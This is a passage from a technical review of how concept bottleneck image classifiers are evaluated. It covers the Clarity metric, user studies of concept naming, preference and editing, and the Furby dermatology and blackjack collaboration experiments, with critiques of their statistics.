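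They also proposed testing the concept list before training, using sparsity as a sign of relevance. A vision-language model scores every concept for an image. The test then converts the 100 highest scores into shares that add up to 1 and calculates their entropy, which is low when a few concepts dominate and at most $\ln 100 \approx 4.61$. On the ImageNet classes, the average entropy was 3.66 for relevant concepts, 4.50 for Roman law concepts and 4.57 for random strings. The gap was much smaller on CUB, with 4.31 for the human-chosen attributes and 4.49 for Roman law concepts. The test can reject an absurd list, but a small difference between two plausible lists would be hard to interpret.

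### The Clarity metric

A count of concepts would be more informative if it also considered whether the concepts were correct. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, combined three quantities, each between 0 and 1:

- Sparsity, $S$, is the share of all concepts that are inactive for an image.
- Precision, $P$, is the share of active concepts that the labels mark as present.
- Accuracy, $A$, is the share of images the model classifies correctly using only its active concepts.

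Clarity is their harmonic mean:

$$\text{Clarity} = \frac{3SPA}{PA + SA + SP}$$

A harmonic mean stays close to its lowest component, so a model can't make up for wrong concepts with high accuracy. A concept counts as active if its value exceeds a threshold. The researchers chose the threshold that gave the highest Clarity on validation data.

Panousis and Marcos tested the metric on CUB, with all 312 attributes, and on SUN, a collection of scene photographs with 102 attributes. Some models learned their concept values from human labels, and others used CLIP's scores. They combined each kind of model with three methods for switching off most concepts for each image. The $\ell_1$ method penalises the total activation, the $\ell_0$ method approximates a penalty on the number of active concepts, and the Bernoulli method treats each concept as a random switch that is usually off. They also tested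 LF-CBM and several other existing models. The table gives some of the results for CUB.

| Concept values from | Selection | Accuracy | Sparsity | Precision | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | Bernoulli | 77.5% | 96.6% | 53.8% | 0.72 |
| Human labels | $\ell_0$ | 80.0% | 84.3% | 33.9% | 0.56 |
| CLIP | Bernoulli | 76.4% | 95.6% | 18.2% | 0.38 |
| CLIP | $\ell_0$ | 83.2% | 83.7% | 15.3% | 0.33 |

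The most accurate model has the lowest Clarity. It activates about 51 of the 312 concepts for each bird, and only about one in seven of those matches the labels. The two Bernoulli models are almost equal in accuracy and sparsity but differ threefold in precision, so neither accuracy nor a count of concepts would distinguish them. Some apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels, because precision here depends on CUB's noisy labels for individual photographs.

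The published Clarity of 0.63 for the standard concept bottleneck model needs correcting, because it is the harmonic mean of only accuracy (61.7%) and precision (65.3%). The three-part formula, which also includes sparsity (93.6%), gives 0.71. This is almost the same as the best model's 0.72, although the standard model has higher concept precision and lower accuracy.

Clarity also changes little with the number of active concepts. With 312 concepts in total, sparsity is 97% if 8 are active and 90% if 32 are. If the best model's accuracy and precision stayed the same, going from 8 to 32 active concepts would lower its Clarity only from 0.72 to 0.70, although the reader would have four times as many concepts to check.

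### Twenty concepts or fifty-four

Panousis and Marcos give the example of a SUN photograph of chaparral, a dry shrubland. The photograph is labeled with 13 concepts. A model trained on human labels selects 20 concepts, 10 of them correct. A model based on CLIP selects 54, 11 of them correct.

| | 20 concepts | 54 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 10/20 = 50% | 11/54 ≈ 20% |
| Share of the 13 true concepts found | 10/13 ≈ 77% | 11/13 ≈ 85% |
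| Wrong concepts | 10 | 43 |

The longer explanation includes one more true concept than the shorter one, but also 33 more wrong ones. Someone who trusts it will be misled by about four in five of its concepts, and someone who checks it against the photograph has to reject 43 entries to find the 11 true ones. The shorter explanation is easier to check but still unreliable, since half its concepts are wrong.

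Precision counts every active concept equally, however much it affects the answer. In one explanation from the paper's user study, a red bill contributed 1.22 to the score and a white belly only 0.0013. Getting the belly wrong would lower precision as much as getting the bill wrong. Weighting concepts by their contribution would bring precision closer to measuring how badly the explanation misleads its reader.

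### Trust in the displayed concepts

To compare Clarity with human judgement, Panousis and Marcos recruited 50 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Participants needed no knowledge of birds. Each person judged 30 explanations from a pool of 800, which covered 100 CUB photographs. An explanation listed the active concepts (up to 70) and how much each contributed for or against the model's answer. From this information alone, participants rated whether the model had classified the bird correctly, on a scale from −2 ("almost sure it's wrong") to +2 ("almost sure it's right"). The researchers called each model's average rating "trust".

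| Measure | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.97 |
| Precision | 0.94 |
| Sparsity | 0.63 |
| Accuracy | −0.47 |

A correlation of 0.97 is very high, but it is between averages for whole models, and there were only eight models (800 explanations of 100 photographs). They fell into two clusters. Models trained on human labels averaged 0.56 for Clarity and 0.79 for trust, while those based on CLIP averaged 0.25 and −0.03. The gap between the clusters could produce most of the correlation even if Clarity predicted trust poorly within each cluster.

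Trusting a model is also different from judging its answers correctly. If participants could tell right answers from wrong ones, more accurate models should have earned higher ratings on average. But ratings correlated negatively with accuracy, although with eight models the correlation was not statistically significant. People seem to have rewarded explanations that looked coherent. Panousis and Marcos argue that low-Clarity explanations leave users unable to judge whether a model is right, but the correlation doesn't test that claim. A better test would compare ratings of correct and incorrect answers from the same model.

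The number of concepts in an explanation accounted for little of the variation in people's trust. Clarity correlated with trust at 0.97 with or without its sparsity component, and adding sparsity to a statistical model that already included Clarity did not improve the model. Sparsity and precision tended to rise together in the bottleneck models tested, so the study can't fully separate the two, but its results give no reason to think that people trust an explanation because it is short.

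### Better understanding or less reading

The experiment by Ramaswamy and colleagues mostly supports the second possibility. Cutting the list from 32 concepts to 8 saved people almost half a minute per photograph, but the concepts they marked led to the model's answer about as often with either list.

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, found a clearer benefit from using fewer features when the explanations people saw were the same length. They compared two versions of an ImageNet classifier whose last layers used the same 2,048 features. The dense version used all of them for every class, and the sparse version used at most a few dozen. Online workers completed 1,000 tasks for each version. In each task, they saw pictures illustrating five features for an unnamed class, along with the features' weights, and guessed which of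 three photographs the model would match most strongly to that class. They were right 63% of the time for the sparse model and 36% for the dense one, where chance is 33%.

Both groups saw five features, so the difference can't be due to one group having less to read. Five features make up a good part of the sparse model's calculation but almost none of the dense model's. The features selected for the sparse model may also have been easier to recognise. The features had pictures rather than names, so the result may not fully apply to named concepts.

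It matters whether a short explanation comes from a model that uses few concepts or from an interface that hides the rest. Srivastava and colleagues removed all but the five largest weights for each class on CUB. This changed the models' answers for 49% of images with LF-CBM and 81% with LaBo, but only 0.12% with VLG-CBM, which already had an NEC of 5. A list of LF-CBM's top five concepts would save a birdwatcher time but often leave out what decided the answer. Any fixed limit, such as the six concepts in the study by Bogani and colleagues, carries the same risk.

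People's preferences may not reveal the difference. Srivastava and colleagues asked online workers to compare the top five concepts of VLG-CBM and LF-CBM on 200 images. The workers slightly preferred VLG-CBM, giving an average rating of 3.33 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant the explanations were equally reasonable. But they had no way of knowing that the LF-CBM list omitted so much.

Even a model that really uses few concepts can mislead people if those concepts don't mean what their names suggest.

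There is a similar gap in the evidence on explaining predictions by showing typical examples. *Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026), which covers such explanations for tabular data, calls for studies of how explanation size affects task performance and response time. For concept bottleneck models, such a study would have to vary the number of concepts the model uses, not just the number shown on screen. Participants would also have to predict the model's answers on new images without an interface that adds up the weights for them.

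## Studies that ask people to name, rate or edit concepts

Papers that introduce a new concept bottleneck model often include a small user study. Participants usually name a concept or rate an explanation. They occasionally edit the model and rarely predict its answers. People can do well at one of these tasks and badly at another.

In the raven example, black wings and a black bill have the same weight for both species. Someone could recognise both features in every photograph and still not know whether the model will answer "crow" or "raven", because only size separates the two scores. They might also like an explanation that lists the two black features, since the bird clearly has both. If "branch" appeared among the raven's concepts, they could sensibly delete it without being able to calculate any of the scores.

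| Ability | Typical task | What success leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Describe what a concept's images have in common | Whether the concept affects the answer |
| Preference | Choose or rate explanations | Whether the explanation is true of the model |
| Prediction | Guess the model's answer for a new image | Whether the user would notice a wrong answer |
| Repair | Change the model so that it makes fewer errors | Whether the user understands the rest of the model |

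None of the five studies below tests prediction. The experiments by Ramaswamy and colleagues and by Wong and colleagues came closer.

### Choosing a phrase for a highlighted region

The BotCL model discovers concepts while it learns to classify images, so its concepts start without names. For each concept, it produces a heat map of where it found the concept. *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people could name the concepts.

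Workers on Mechanical Turk looked at test images with one concept's heat map and chose from a fixed list the phrases that best described it, or answered "none of them". Twenty people judged each concept from a model of handwritten digits, and 30 judged each one from a model of CUB's birds. For comparison, the researchers also tested random scribbles and regions they had marked by hand on the same images.

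The researchers calculated three scores. The discovery rate is the share of responses other than "none of them". Agreement is the share of pairs of participants who gave exactly the same response. Overlap measures how similar the responses to different concepts were, so a lower value is better.

| Images | Source of the regions | Discovery rate | Agreement | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Marked by hand | 100% | 0.84 | 0.07 |
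| Digits | BotCL | 82.5% | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| Digits | Random scribbles | 12.2% | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Birds | Marked by hand | 94.9% | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Birds | BotCL | 87.4% | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Birds | Random scribbles | 21.2% | 0.20 | 0.57 |

Agreement is a strict score. If 22 of 30 people chose "head" and the other eight chose "beak", only 259 of the 435 pairs of answers would match, for a score of 0.60. BotCL's 0.53 on the birds is therefore a good result, close to the score for regions marked by hand. The overlap scores on the birds are less useful, because scribbles scored almost as well as the hand-marked regions.

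This is one of the better-controlled naming studies because it includes two comparisons. The scribbles show how often people find a pattern where there is none, and the hand-marked regions show how much agreement is realistic to expect.

People can agree on a phrase for a region more easily than they can identify what the model responds to there. One of BotCL's concepts covered the head of a yellow-headed blackbird. When Wang and colleagues switched it off and searched for the most similar images, the search returned more birds with black heads. The concept therefore seems to have carried information about colour, which participants could have missed even if they had all labelled it "head".

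A phrase can also leave out information that the model uses. BotCL's accuracy fell when training pushed the concept values harder towards 0 or 1. The researchers think this happened because the values also encoded details such as how much of the image a concept covered. This is a form of leakage that a high agreement score would not reveal.

### Judging a name that a program chose

Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, automated the naming and asked people to check the result. Like FaCT, their model uses a sparse autoencoder, which here rewrites CLIP's image features as a combination of 8,192 units. Each unit $c$ has a vector $p_c$ in the space that CLIP uses for both images and text. A program compares this vector with CLIP's vectors for 20,000 common English words, $T(v)$, and picks the closest:

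$$\text{name}_c = \arg\max_v \cos(p_c, T(v))$$

The survey covered 15 of these units and nine of CLIP's original units, which CLIP-Dissect had named. For each unit, 22 people saw its name and 12 images that strongly activated it, four from each of three image collections. They rated, from 1 to 5, whether the images shared a concept and whether the name described it. If they saw no shared concept, they could mark the second question "not applicable".

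People found the autoencoder's units more consistent than CLIP's original ones, and generally better named. Ratings of consistency fell as the match between unit and name got weaker, and people could not recognise any concept in some weakly matched units. Other units were consistent but had poor names.

Some of the poor names may be due to the word list, which contained only single words. For example, the program gave the same name to two units that responded to different kinds of bridge. When the researchers added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the list, the program chose those names. When they removed "bridge", it chose "prague" and "lisbon", two cities with well-known bridges of these kinds.

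Two features of the survey could have raised the ratings. Participants saw the name together with the images, so a word like "window" could have helped them find a common theme. A control with randomly assigned names would have measured this effect. The survey also opened with worked examples that suggested which ratings to give, such as high ratings for a set of yellow images named "yellow". These influences applied to both kinds of unit, so they cast more doubt on the absolute ratings than on the comparison.

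The sample was also small, and it came from the whole dictionary of units rather than from those that matter most for classification. Showing only the images that activate each unit most strongly can hide mistakes. Rao and colleagues describe a unit named "plane" that was active for a photograph of an airport terminal, and they warn that units may respond to things that often appear alongside the named concept.

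### Choosing the better explanation

In preference studies, people say which explanation they like rather than what a concept means. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses one to evaluate MM-CBM, a model with one concept layer for images and another for text. To score a class, the model multiplies the image's value for each concept by the class name's value for the same concept and adds up the products, so it can handle class names absent from its training data.

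Participants compared MM-CBM's explanations with those from SpLiCE, an earlier method that describes CLIP's image features as a sparse combination of concepts. They saw 100 random ImageNet photographs with the correct labels, along with each method's top five concepts and their weights. The researchers tested two versions of MM-CBM, one trained on ImageNet and a zero-shot version trained only on other images.

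| Version of MM-CBM | Judged more relevant than SpLiCE | Judged more informative |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet | 64.5% | 66.6% |
| Zero-shot | 55.3% | 56.3% |

The zero-shot comparison is fairer because the zero-shot version used SpLiCE's general vocabulary of 15,000 concepts, whereas the ImageNet version used one that a language model wrote for ImageNet's classes. Much of the preference for the ImageNet version may therefore come from better-chosen words or from training on the same kind of images, rather than from the model's design.

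The paper doesn't give the number of participants, so it's also unclear how reliable the smaller preference is. A result of 55% could easily occur by chance in 100 independent judgments, but in 1,000 it would be good evidence of a slight preference.

The same paper reports a much larger comparison, of 5,000 pairs of explanations, judged by models instead of people. Shi and colleagues asked two vision-language models, LLaVA 1.5 and Llama 3.2, to explain why each image belonged to its class. Each model then compared the other's explanations with those from MM-CBM and chose the one with "more informative visual concepts". MM-CBM won 88.7% of the comparisons with LLaVA and 65.8% of those with Llama. The second figure is close to the human result, but it measures only how often LLaVA, a small model from 2023, chose a list of concepts over Llama's description.

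Neither comparison tests whether the listed concepts determined the model's answer, but a separate experiment without participants does. On ImageNet, MM-CBM was 81.7% accurate. Its accuracy fell only to 79.2% when a program removed everything but the three concepts that contributed most to each answer, but to 54.9% when the program kept three randomly chosen contributing concepts instead. Deleting the top three concepts cut accuracy to 12.9%, compared with 47.8% for deleting three at random.

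This result is partly due to how the two versions compute their scores. The ImageNet version adds up only the five largest contributions, so the five concepts shown to participants account for its whole score. The zero-shot version uses every concept with a positive value, so its score also depends on concepts that participants couldn't see.

A further check asked people to judge whether a concept was visible in an image, rather than to state a preference, for 453 pairs of a concept and an image. MM-CBM's training labels come from an object detector, which looks only for concepts associated with the image's class. People confirmed 90.7% of the concepts that the detector had marked as present. They could also see 72.9% of a sample of concepts that the detector had not looked for but that had high values in the model.

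### Rating explanations of correct answers

Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, divided the quality of an explanation into three statements, which participants rated from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree):

- The concepts are visually identifiable.
- They faithfully describe the image.
- There is a clear causal relationship between the explanation and the prediction.

The PCBM-ReD model finds patterns in CLIP's image features and uses language models to name them. A language model then scores each candidate concept from 1 to 10, and the researchers keep only those that score above 6. The study compared the full method with a version that skips this scoring and with LaBo, whose concepts come from a language model that isn't given the images.

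Each of 39 volunteers rated ten explanations, covering two of the three methods and five kinds of image, including birds, flowers and food. The full method had the highest average ratings, and all the differences between methods were statistically significant. But LaBo did better on food. Gong and colleagues suggest that vision-language models struggle to describe a cooked dish without naming it, while a language model can list its usual ingredients. Results for any one kind of image are fairly uncertain, because each method had 26 explanations per kind.

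The first statement helps identify concepts that can't be seen in a photograph. One sample question showed a foxglove with the explanation "used in medicinal teas and tinctures", which may be true of the plant but isn't visible in the image. The ratings suggest that PCBM-ReD's scoring step removes many such concepts.

Volunteers had no way to judge the third statement, because they saw a photograph, a prediction and a few concepts, but never saw the prediction change when a concept changed. They could only say whether the concepts seemed like good reasons for the prediction. An explanation of "raven" that listed a large body and a heavy bill would get a high rating even if the model had relied on the background.

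Showing only correct predictions makes this problem worse. If the model correctly identifies a lorikeet, almost any true description of the bird will seem to support the prediction. An explanation matters more when the prediction is wrong, because it might help the user notice the error, and ratings of correct predictions can't test whether it does. Panousis and Marcos did include wrong predictions in their study of Clarity.

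The explanations were also very incomplete. PCBM-ReD represents each image as a weighted sum of concepts, and its published settings start the search for the best number of concepts at 650. Volunteers rated only the few concepts that contributed most (three in the sample questions), so their ratings apply to a small part of the calculation.

### Deleting concepts from a faulty model

Editing studies have an advantage over rating studies because researchers can measure whether the model improves. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) asked people to repair the type of model the paper introduced, which Aysel and colleagues later tested for grounding. These edits change the label predictor, so they affect every image, unlike an intervention on a single photograph.

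The researchers built nine five-class tasks from MetaShift, a collection of photographs. In each task, the training photographs of one class contained a misleading cue. For instance, every training photograph of a keyboard also contained a cat, but the test photographs of keyboards did not. A model trained on such pictures can learn to treat a cat as evidence of a keyboard.

Thirty volunteers, recruited as machine-learning practitioners and researchers, edited the model for each task. They saw the names of the five classes and the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class, and chose which concepts to delete. They didn't know which companion was misleading and got no feedback on accuracy until the end. On average, they deleted 3.65 concepts and took 34 seconds per task.

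Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared these edits with three alternatives. Random deletion removed the same number of concepts from the same ten. Greedy deletion also removed that number, at each step removing the concept whose deletion most improved accuracy on the test photographs. Fine-tuning retrained the model on images like the test photographs. The last two used information the volunteers lacked, so they show roughly how much improvement was possible. The table gives accuracy on the affected class, averaged over the nine tasks. The hybrid model has an extra part that uses image features directly.

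| Edit | Concepts only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.2% |
| Random deletion | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| Volunteers' deletion | 71.9% | 73.6% |
| Greedy deletion | 74.0% | 76.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 82.4% | 85.6% |

The volunteers improved the models about four-fifths as much as greedy deletion did and about half as much as fine-tuning did. All 30 volunteers improved the models on average, but only eight improved every model. Random deletion made the models slightly worse, so the benefit came from choosing the right concepts to delete, not simply from having fewer.

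This is also indirect evidence that the concept names were meaningful. Volunteers saw no photographs, so they had little information besides the names. If the names had been arbitrary, choosing concepts that sounded unrelated to keyboards should have worked no better than choosing at random.

The gains were uneven. In the hybrid model, accuracy on keyboards rose from 52% to 78.8%, and accuracy on cars, which had always appeared with snow, rose from 64% to 80.7%. These two tasks accounted for about half of the total gain. For paintings, which had always appeared with lamps, average accuracy didn't change. Nine tasks are too few to show what kinds of fault people can repair, no matter how many volunteers edit each one.

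Deleting a concept can also have an unwanted side effect, because it reduces the total weight behind one class while the other classes keep theirs. In a separate experiment with ten tasks, the researchers deleted the misleading concept themselves and tested a way to compensate. They multiplied each remaining positive weight by

$$1 + \frac{\text{sum of deleted weights}}{\text{sum of remaining weights}}$$

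Suppose the weights for "keyboard" are 2 for cat, 3 for keys and 1 for desk. If a user deletes "cat", the adjustment multiplies the other weights by $1 + 2/4 = 1.5$, making them 4.5 and 1.5 and keeping the total at 6. Deletion alone raised accuracy from 65.6% to 68.6%, while deletion with this adjustment raised it to 75.0%. How well a repair works therefore depends partly on what the software does after the user makes a choice.

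The hybrid model gained less in this experiment, about 6 percentage points compared with 9. Yuksekgonul and colleagues suggest that its extra part still held information about the deleted concept. In the volunteers' study, the two kinds of model gained almost equally.

Rao and colleagues made a similar repair to their own model, whose concepts a program had named. They trained it to separate land birds from water birds on photographs in which the background always matched the type of bird, and kept five concepts for each class. They then deleted the concepts whose names weren't about birds, such as "forest" and "beach". On test images with mixed backgrounds, accuracy rose from 82.8% to 89.4%, and for water birds on land it rose from 57.5% to 71.3%. Because the researchers had designed the test and knew the fault in advance, the result shows that the names were good enough to act on, but not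 that a user would have found the problem.

The volunteers in the keyboard study also had help. They were instructed to remove concepts that might stop the model from working in the real world, and advised to look for ones that seemed unrelated to the class. Someone could follow this advice by comparing words, without knowing how the model reaches its answers. A language model given the same ten names might do as well, but the study didn't include that comparison.

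Every model in the study had a fault, and volunteers knew which class to edit. In practice, someone would first have to decide whether the model needed repair. A concept that looks irrelevant can also be useful evidence. A stricter test would mix sound models with faulty ones and measure the harm from needless deletions as well as the gains.

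## Dermatologists and blackjack players working with a model

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) studied people making decisions with a model's help, rather than naming, rating or deleting concepts. They ran one experiment with dermatology clinicians and one with people playing blackjack. They describe these as the first human studies of concept bottleneck models in a joint task. Many participants could change the concepts themselves, whereas a program made the changes in the tests by Koh and colleagues.

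### Skin lesions and card hands

The 12 clinicians were doctors, consultants or trainees with expertise in dermatology. They all looked at the same ten photographs and diagnosed each as either malignant melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The screen showed the photograph, the model's diagnosis and a scrollable list of 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale". Each concept had a slider from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), and the model updated its diagnosis whenever a clinician moved one. Half the clinicians also saw a heat map for each concept. The model was 88.5% accurate on its test images but got only seven of these ten right.

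The blackjack study had 104 players, mostly students and university staff. In blackjack, a player tries to get closer to 21 than the dealer without going over. On each turn, players could take another card, stop, or give up the hand for a smaller loss. The model used a picture of the cards to predict concepts such as the player's total and the dealer's first card, then recommended a move. A move counted as correct if it matched a published strategy guide, so luck with the cards didn't affect accuracy. Each player played one game alone and then 14 with the model.

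Half the players had a model that recommended the correct move 98.9% of the time. The other half had a model trained on a deck whose aces and sevens looked different, which lowered the rate to 81.3%. Concept accuracy was 99.8% for the first model and 96.4% for the second. The paper's results section mistakenly gives these concept accuracies as the accuracy of the recommended moves, which makes the weaker model look almost as good as the stronger one.

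Each model came with four interfaces, making eight groups of about 13 players. The simplest interface showed only the recommended move. The others added concepts, then sliders, then heat maps. According to Furby's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Interpreting Concept Models For Effective Human-Machine Collaboration*, players who had concepts without sliders saw only three concepts, while players with sliders could see the full list. A difference between those groups could therefore come from the longer list as well as the sliders.

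### Who moved the sliders

Seven of the 12 clinicians and 23 of the 52 players with sliders changed at least one concept. The clinicians made 93 changes on 32 of the 120 images they judged between them. The players made 243 changes over 60 moves in 728 games.

Furby and colleagues counted a change to a concept as an error correction if the participant adjusted that concept only once for the image and left the slider within 0.1 of either end. They called every other change a feature adjustment and treated it mainly as a way to explore how the model would react.

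| Participants | Error corrections | Feature adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 48 | 45 |
| Players with the accurate model | 11 | 73 |
| Players with the less accurate model | 72 | 87 |

Players made more corrections when the model made more mistakes. But the categories "exploring" and "correcting an error" depend on how the slider moved, so they may not match what people intended. For example, a clinician who sets "scale" to 0.8 because it is probably present counts as exploring, while one who drags it to 1 out of curiosity and leaves it there counts as correcting an error.

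Clinicians made fewer changes after the first few images. Players also made fewer changes over time when the model predicted the concepts correctly, but they kept making about two per move when it predicted them incorrectly. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that people explored the model at first and later intervened only where necessary. They acknowledge that the novelty may also have worn off, although that wouldn't explain why players kept correcting wrong concepts.

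### Accuracy with concepts and with sliders

Players chose the correct move 74.4% of the time in the game they played alone. The table gives their accuracy with a model, averaged by player.

| What players had | Accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Move and three concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Sliders, never used | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Sliders, used | 83.8% | 84.3% |
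| Sliders and heat maps, sliders never used | 83.4% | 83.5% |
| Sliders and heat maps, sliders used | 83.4% | 86.6% |

Players who saw three concepts were more accurate than those who saw only the recommended move (p = .042). This is encouraging, but the evidence is weak. The test was one-tailed, meaning it looked for a difference in one direction only. A two-tailed test would give about .084, above the usual threshold of .05, and the researchers ran several other tests without adjusting for how many they ran.

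Players who used the sliders were not significantly more accurate than players without sliders (p = .27) or players who had sliders but didn't use them (p = .195). With the less accurate model, slider users did better than non-users in both pairs of groups, which makes sense because they had more mistakes to fix. But the 23 users were spread over four groups, and they had chosen to use the sliders, so they may have differed from the others in skill or effort. They also changed concepts on only two or three moves each, on average, so their accuracy mostly reflects moves on which they changed nothing, and even a large benefit on the other moves would barely raise it.

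Some summary rows in the paper's table of players' accuracy look misaligned. The rows for all players with each model repeat the figures for players who saw only the recommended move. The row for slider users gives 83.3%, lower than any of the four groups it should combine, so the researchers may have swapped it with the row for non-users (84.7%). These problems don't affect the group figures above. But a breakdown by self-rated skill in Furby's thesis puts nine of ten subgroups at 89% or higher, which is hard to reconcile with an overall accuracy of 83.6%.

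The clinicians were right 78.3% of the time, compared with 70% for the model on the same images. Those who used the sliders scored 78.6% and those who didn't scored 78.0% (p = .46). Clinicians with heat maps scored 81.7%, compared with 75.0% for those without, but with six people in each group the difference could be chance (p = .09).

Bogani and colleagues point out that no clinician worked without the model or saw only its diagnosis, so the study can't show whether the model helped the clinicians or misled them. Bogani and colleagues also criticise the blackjack study for its small groups and for having no group that played without support. The solo game partly fills that gap, but it was a single game and came first, when players had less practice.

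### Better concepts without better answers

When Koh and colleagues had a program correct concepts, the model's errors usually fell. Researchers still use programs to test what they call human intervention. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a model whose bottleneck is a written caption. A program added one concept from the correct class to each caption, and accuracy rose by 12 to 14 percentage points on the classes the model most often got wrong. Shi and colleagues had a program raise the value of every concept that an image's labels marked as present, which increased accuracy on ImageNet from 81.7% to 87.1%. A user would not know the correct class or have the labels.

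Furby and colleagues repeated the test with the changes people actually made. They measured the concepts' precision, their recall (the share of present concepts that the model finds) and the accuracy of the model's answer.

| Model | Concepts after people's changes | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Mostly as accurate or better | About the same or slightly worse |
| Blackjack, accurate | Less precise; recall fell, then recovered | Worse |
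| Blackjack, less accurate | More accurate | The same or better |

They conclude that people's changes often improved the concepts without improving the answer. The skin study supports this best. With the accurate blackjack model, the changes made the concepts worse, so worse answers are expected. That model had also been right on every move where players intervened, so their changes could not improve its accuracy. With the less accurate model, better concepts tended to bring better answers for the first few changes. Beyond about four, there is too little data to judge.

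Furby and colleagues think the skin result arose because people and the model use concepts differently. Clinicians presumably changed the concepts they considered important, but only 14 of their 93 changes altered the model's diagnosis. This explanation is plausible, but the paper doesn't report what happens when a program gives the same model all the true concepts. If that improved the diagnosis, the likely problem would be the clinicians' choice of concepts; otherwise, the problem would be the concept list or the label predictor.

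The list of concepts may be inadequate. The skin model learned its concepts from SkinCon, and on that image set Shin and colleagues still had an error of about 29% after they corrected every concept. They used a different model, so the comparison is rough, but if a similar limit applies here, even perfect corrections would leave the model's accuracy at about 70%, where it already was.

The label predictor may also have been a poor fit for the clinicians' task. It had learned to separate malignant from benign lesions of many kinds, and the researchers relabelled its two outputs "malignant melanoma" and "seborrhoeic keratosis" for the study. A feature that helps a dermatologist tell those two conditions apart may be of little use for judging malignancy in general, so the predictor could respond weakly to a sensible correction. The resulting mismatch between people and model would come from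 the choice of training task, not from concept models as such.

Furby trained the label predictors independently, using concept values of zero or one. A clinician who set the "scale" slider to 0.6 to express doubt therefore gave the predictor a value that wasn't in its training data. Bogani and colleagues similarly argue that intermediate values of a yes-or-no concept are hard to interpret. The published counts of feature adjustments don't show how often people chose such values, because they also include repeated changes to one concept.

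In blackjack, even a correct change could briefly produce an impossible hand. If the model predicts a total of 16 when the hand is 17, the player has to raise the concept for 17 and lower the one for 16, and after the first step the hand has either two totals or none. In simulations by Verghese and colleagues, partly corrected concept lists could also make predictions worse.

Finally, about half the clinicians' changes may not have been attempts to correct anything. Someone who asks what the model would predict if a lesion had no scale isn't trying to improve its diagnosis, so a wrong prediction is not a failed correction. The skin study, with only 32 images, is too small to distinguish between these explanations. It does give good reason not to assume that users will achieve the same gains as a program, since users change only a few concepts, often for purposes other than correction.

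### Agreement as a measure of trust

Furby and colleagues measured trust by how often participants gave the same answer as the model. Clinicians agreed with the model's diagnosis 81.8% of the time when they did not intervene, and with its original diagnosis 65.6% of the time when they did. The model was right on 70% of the images, so the researchers concluded that interventions brought trust closer to the level its accuracy justified.

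Clinicians can agree with the model as often as it is correct and still trust it inappropriately. Suppose the model gets seven of ten images right and there are only two possible diagnoses. A clinician who agrees with the model on those seven and disagrees on the other three is right every time. Another who agrees on all three mistakes and four of the correct answers is right on only four images, though both clinicians agree with the model 70% of the time. Clinicians also chose where to intervene, and they probably intervened more often when they already doubted the diagnosis, so the lower agreement could be a cause of the changes instead of an effect.

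In blackjack, the researchers concluded that interventions increased agreement (p = .041). This depends on what counts as agreeing:

| Player's move compared with | Moves without changes | Moves with changes |
|---|---|---|
| The model's first recommendation | 77.1% | 76.7% |
| Its recommendation after all changes | – | 83.3% |
| Any recommendation it made | 77.1% | 86.7% |

The reported p-value fits the last row, which gives a player who changes the recommendation more than one chance to match it. A similar one-tailed test using the final recommendation gives a p-value of about .13. The problem is worse in the skin study, where any choice a clinician makes counts as agreement once their changes have switched the model from one diagnosis to the other. On images where clinicians made changes, agreement was 78.1% by this measure, but agreement with the final diagnosis was 65.6%, the same as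 with the original one.

Both tests also seem to treat every decision as independent, but a few people made most of the changes, so the p-values are probably too low.

Agreement can also come from knowledge instead of trust. A player who has memorised the strategy guide would agree with the accurate model almost every time without looking at its recommendations. A novice could also agree every time by copying the recommendations without understanding them.

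With sliders, players agreed with the accurate model more often but were no more accurate themselves, so Furby and colleagues suggest that the sliders led players to trust it too much. But a player who always followed the model's original advice would have been right almost 99% of the time. If the sliders did mislead players, it is more likely because players made the concept values less accurate and then followed the altered recommendation.

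### Ratings of explanations people never saw

At the end, participants rated the explanations on the System Causability Scale, a questionnaire introduced by Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2020), in *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*. It has ten statements, such as "I understood the explanations within the context of my work", each rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The score is the sum of the ratings divided by 50:

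$$\text{SCS} = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{10} r_i$$

Someone who answers "neutral" to every statement scores 0.60, and the lowest possible score is 0.20. The clinicians averaged 0.68, between "neutral" and "agree". Furby and colleagues describe this score as average, but Holzinger and colleagues give 68 as the average for a different questionnaire, the System Usability Scale, which has different statements and scoring.

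The blackjack groups' ratings ranged from 0.71 to 0.78. Players with the accurate model and three concepts gave the highest ratings, but those who saw only its recommended move gave 0.74, the same as three of the six groups with concepts. The paper also compares players who used the sliders (0.70) with those who did not (0.76), but this comparison is unreliable because the column for non-users exactly repeats another group's figures.

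Some participants didn't know what they were rating. One clinician wrote, "I am not sure what you mean by 'explanations'", and marked most statements neutral. Players who saw only a recommended move had no explanations to rate, but they still rated their understanding of the explanations at an average of 4.08 and 4.15 out of 5, about the same as the groups that had concepts, sliders and heat maps.

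## Phishing emails and sparrows: 705 people with and without concept support

The experiments by Furby and colleagues could not reliably separate the benefit of concepts from the benefit of a model's advice. Bogani and colleagues ran two larger experiments to do this. In one, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and in the other, 342 people told two species of sparrow apart.

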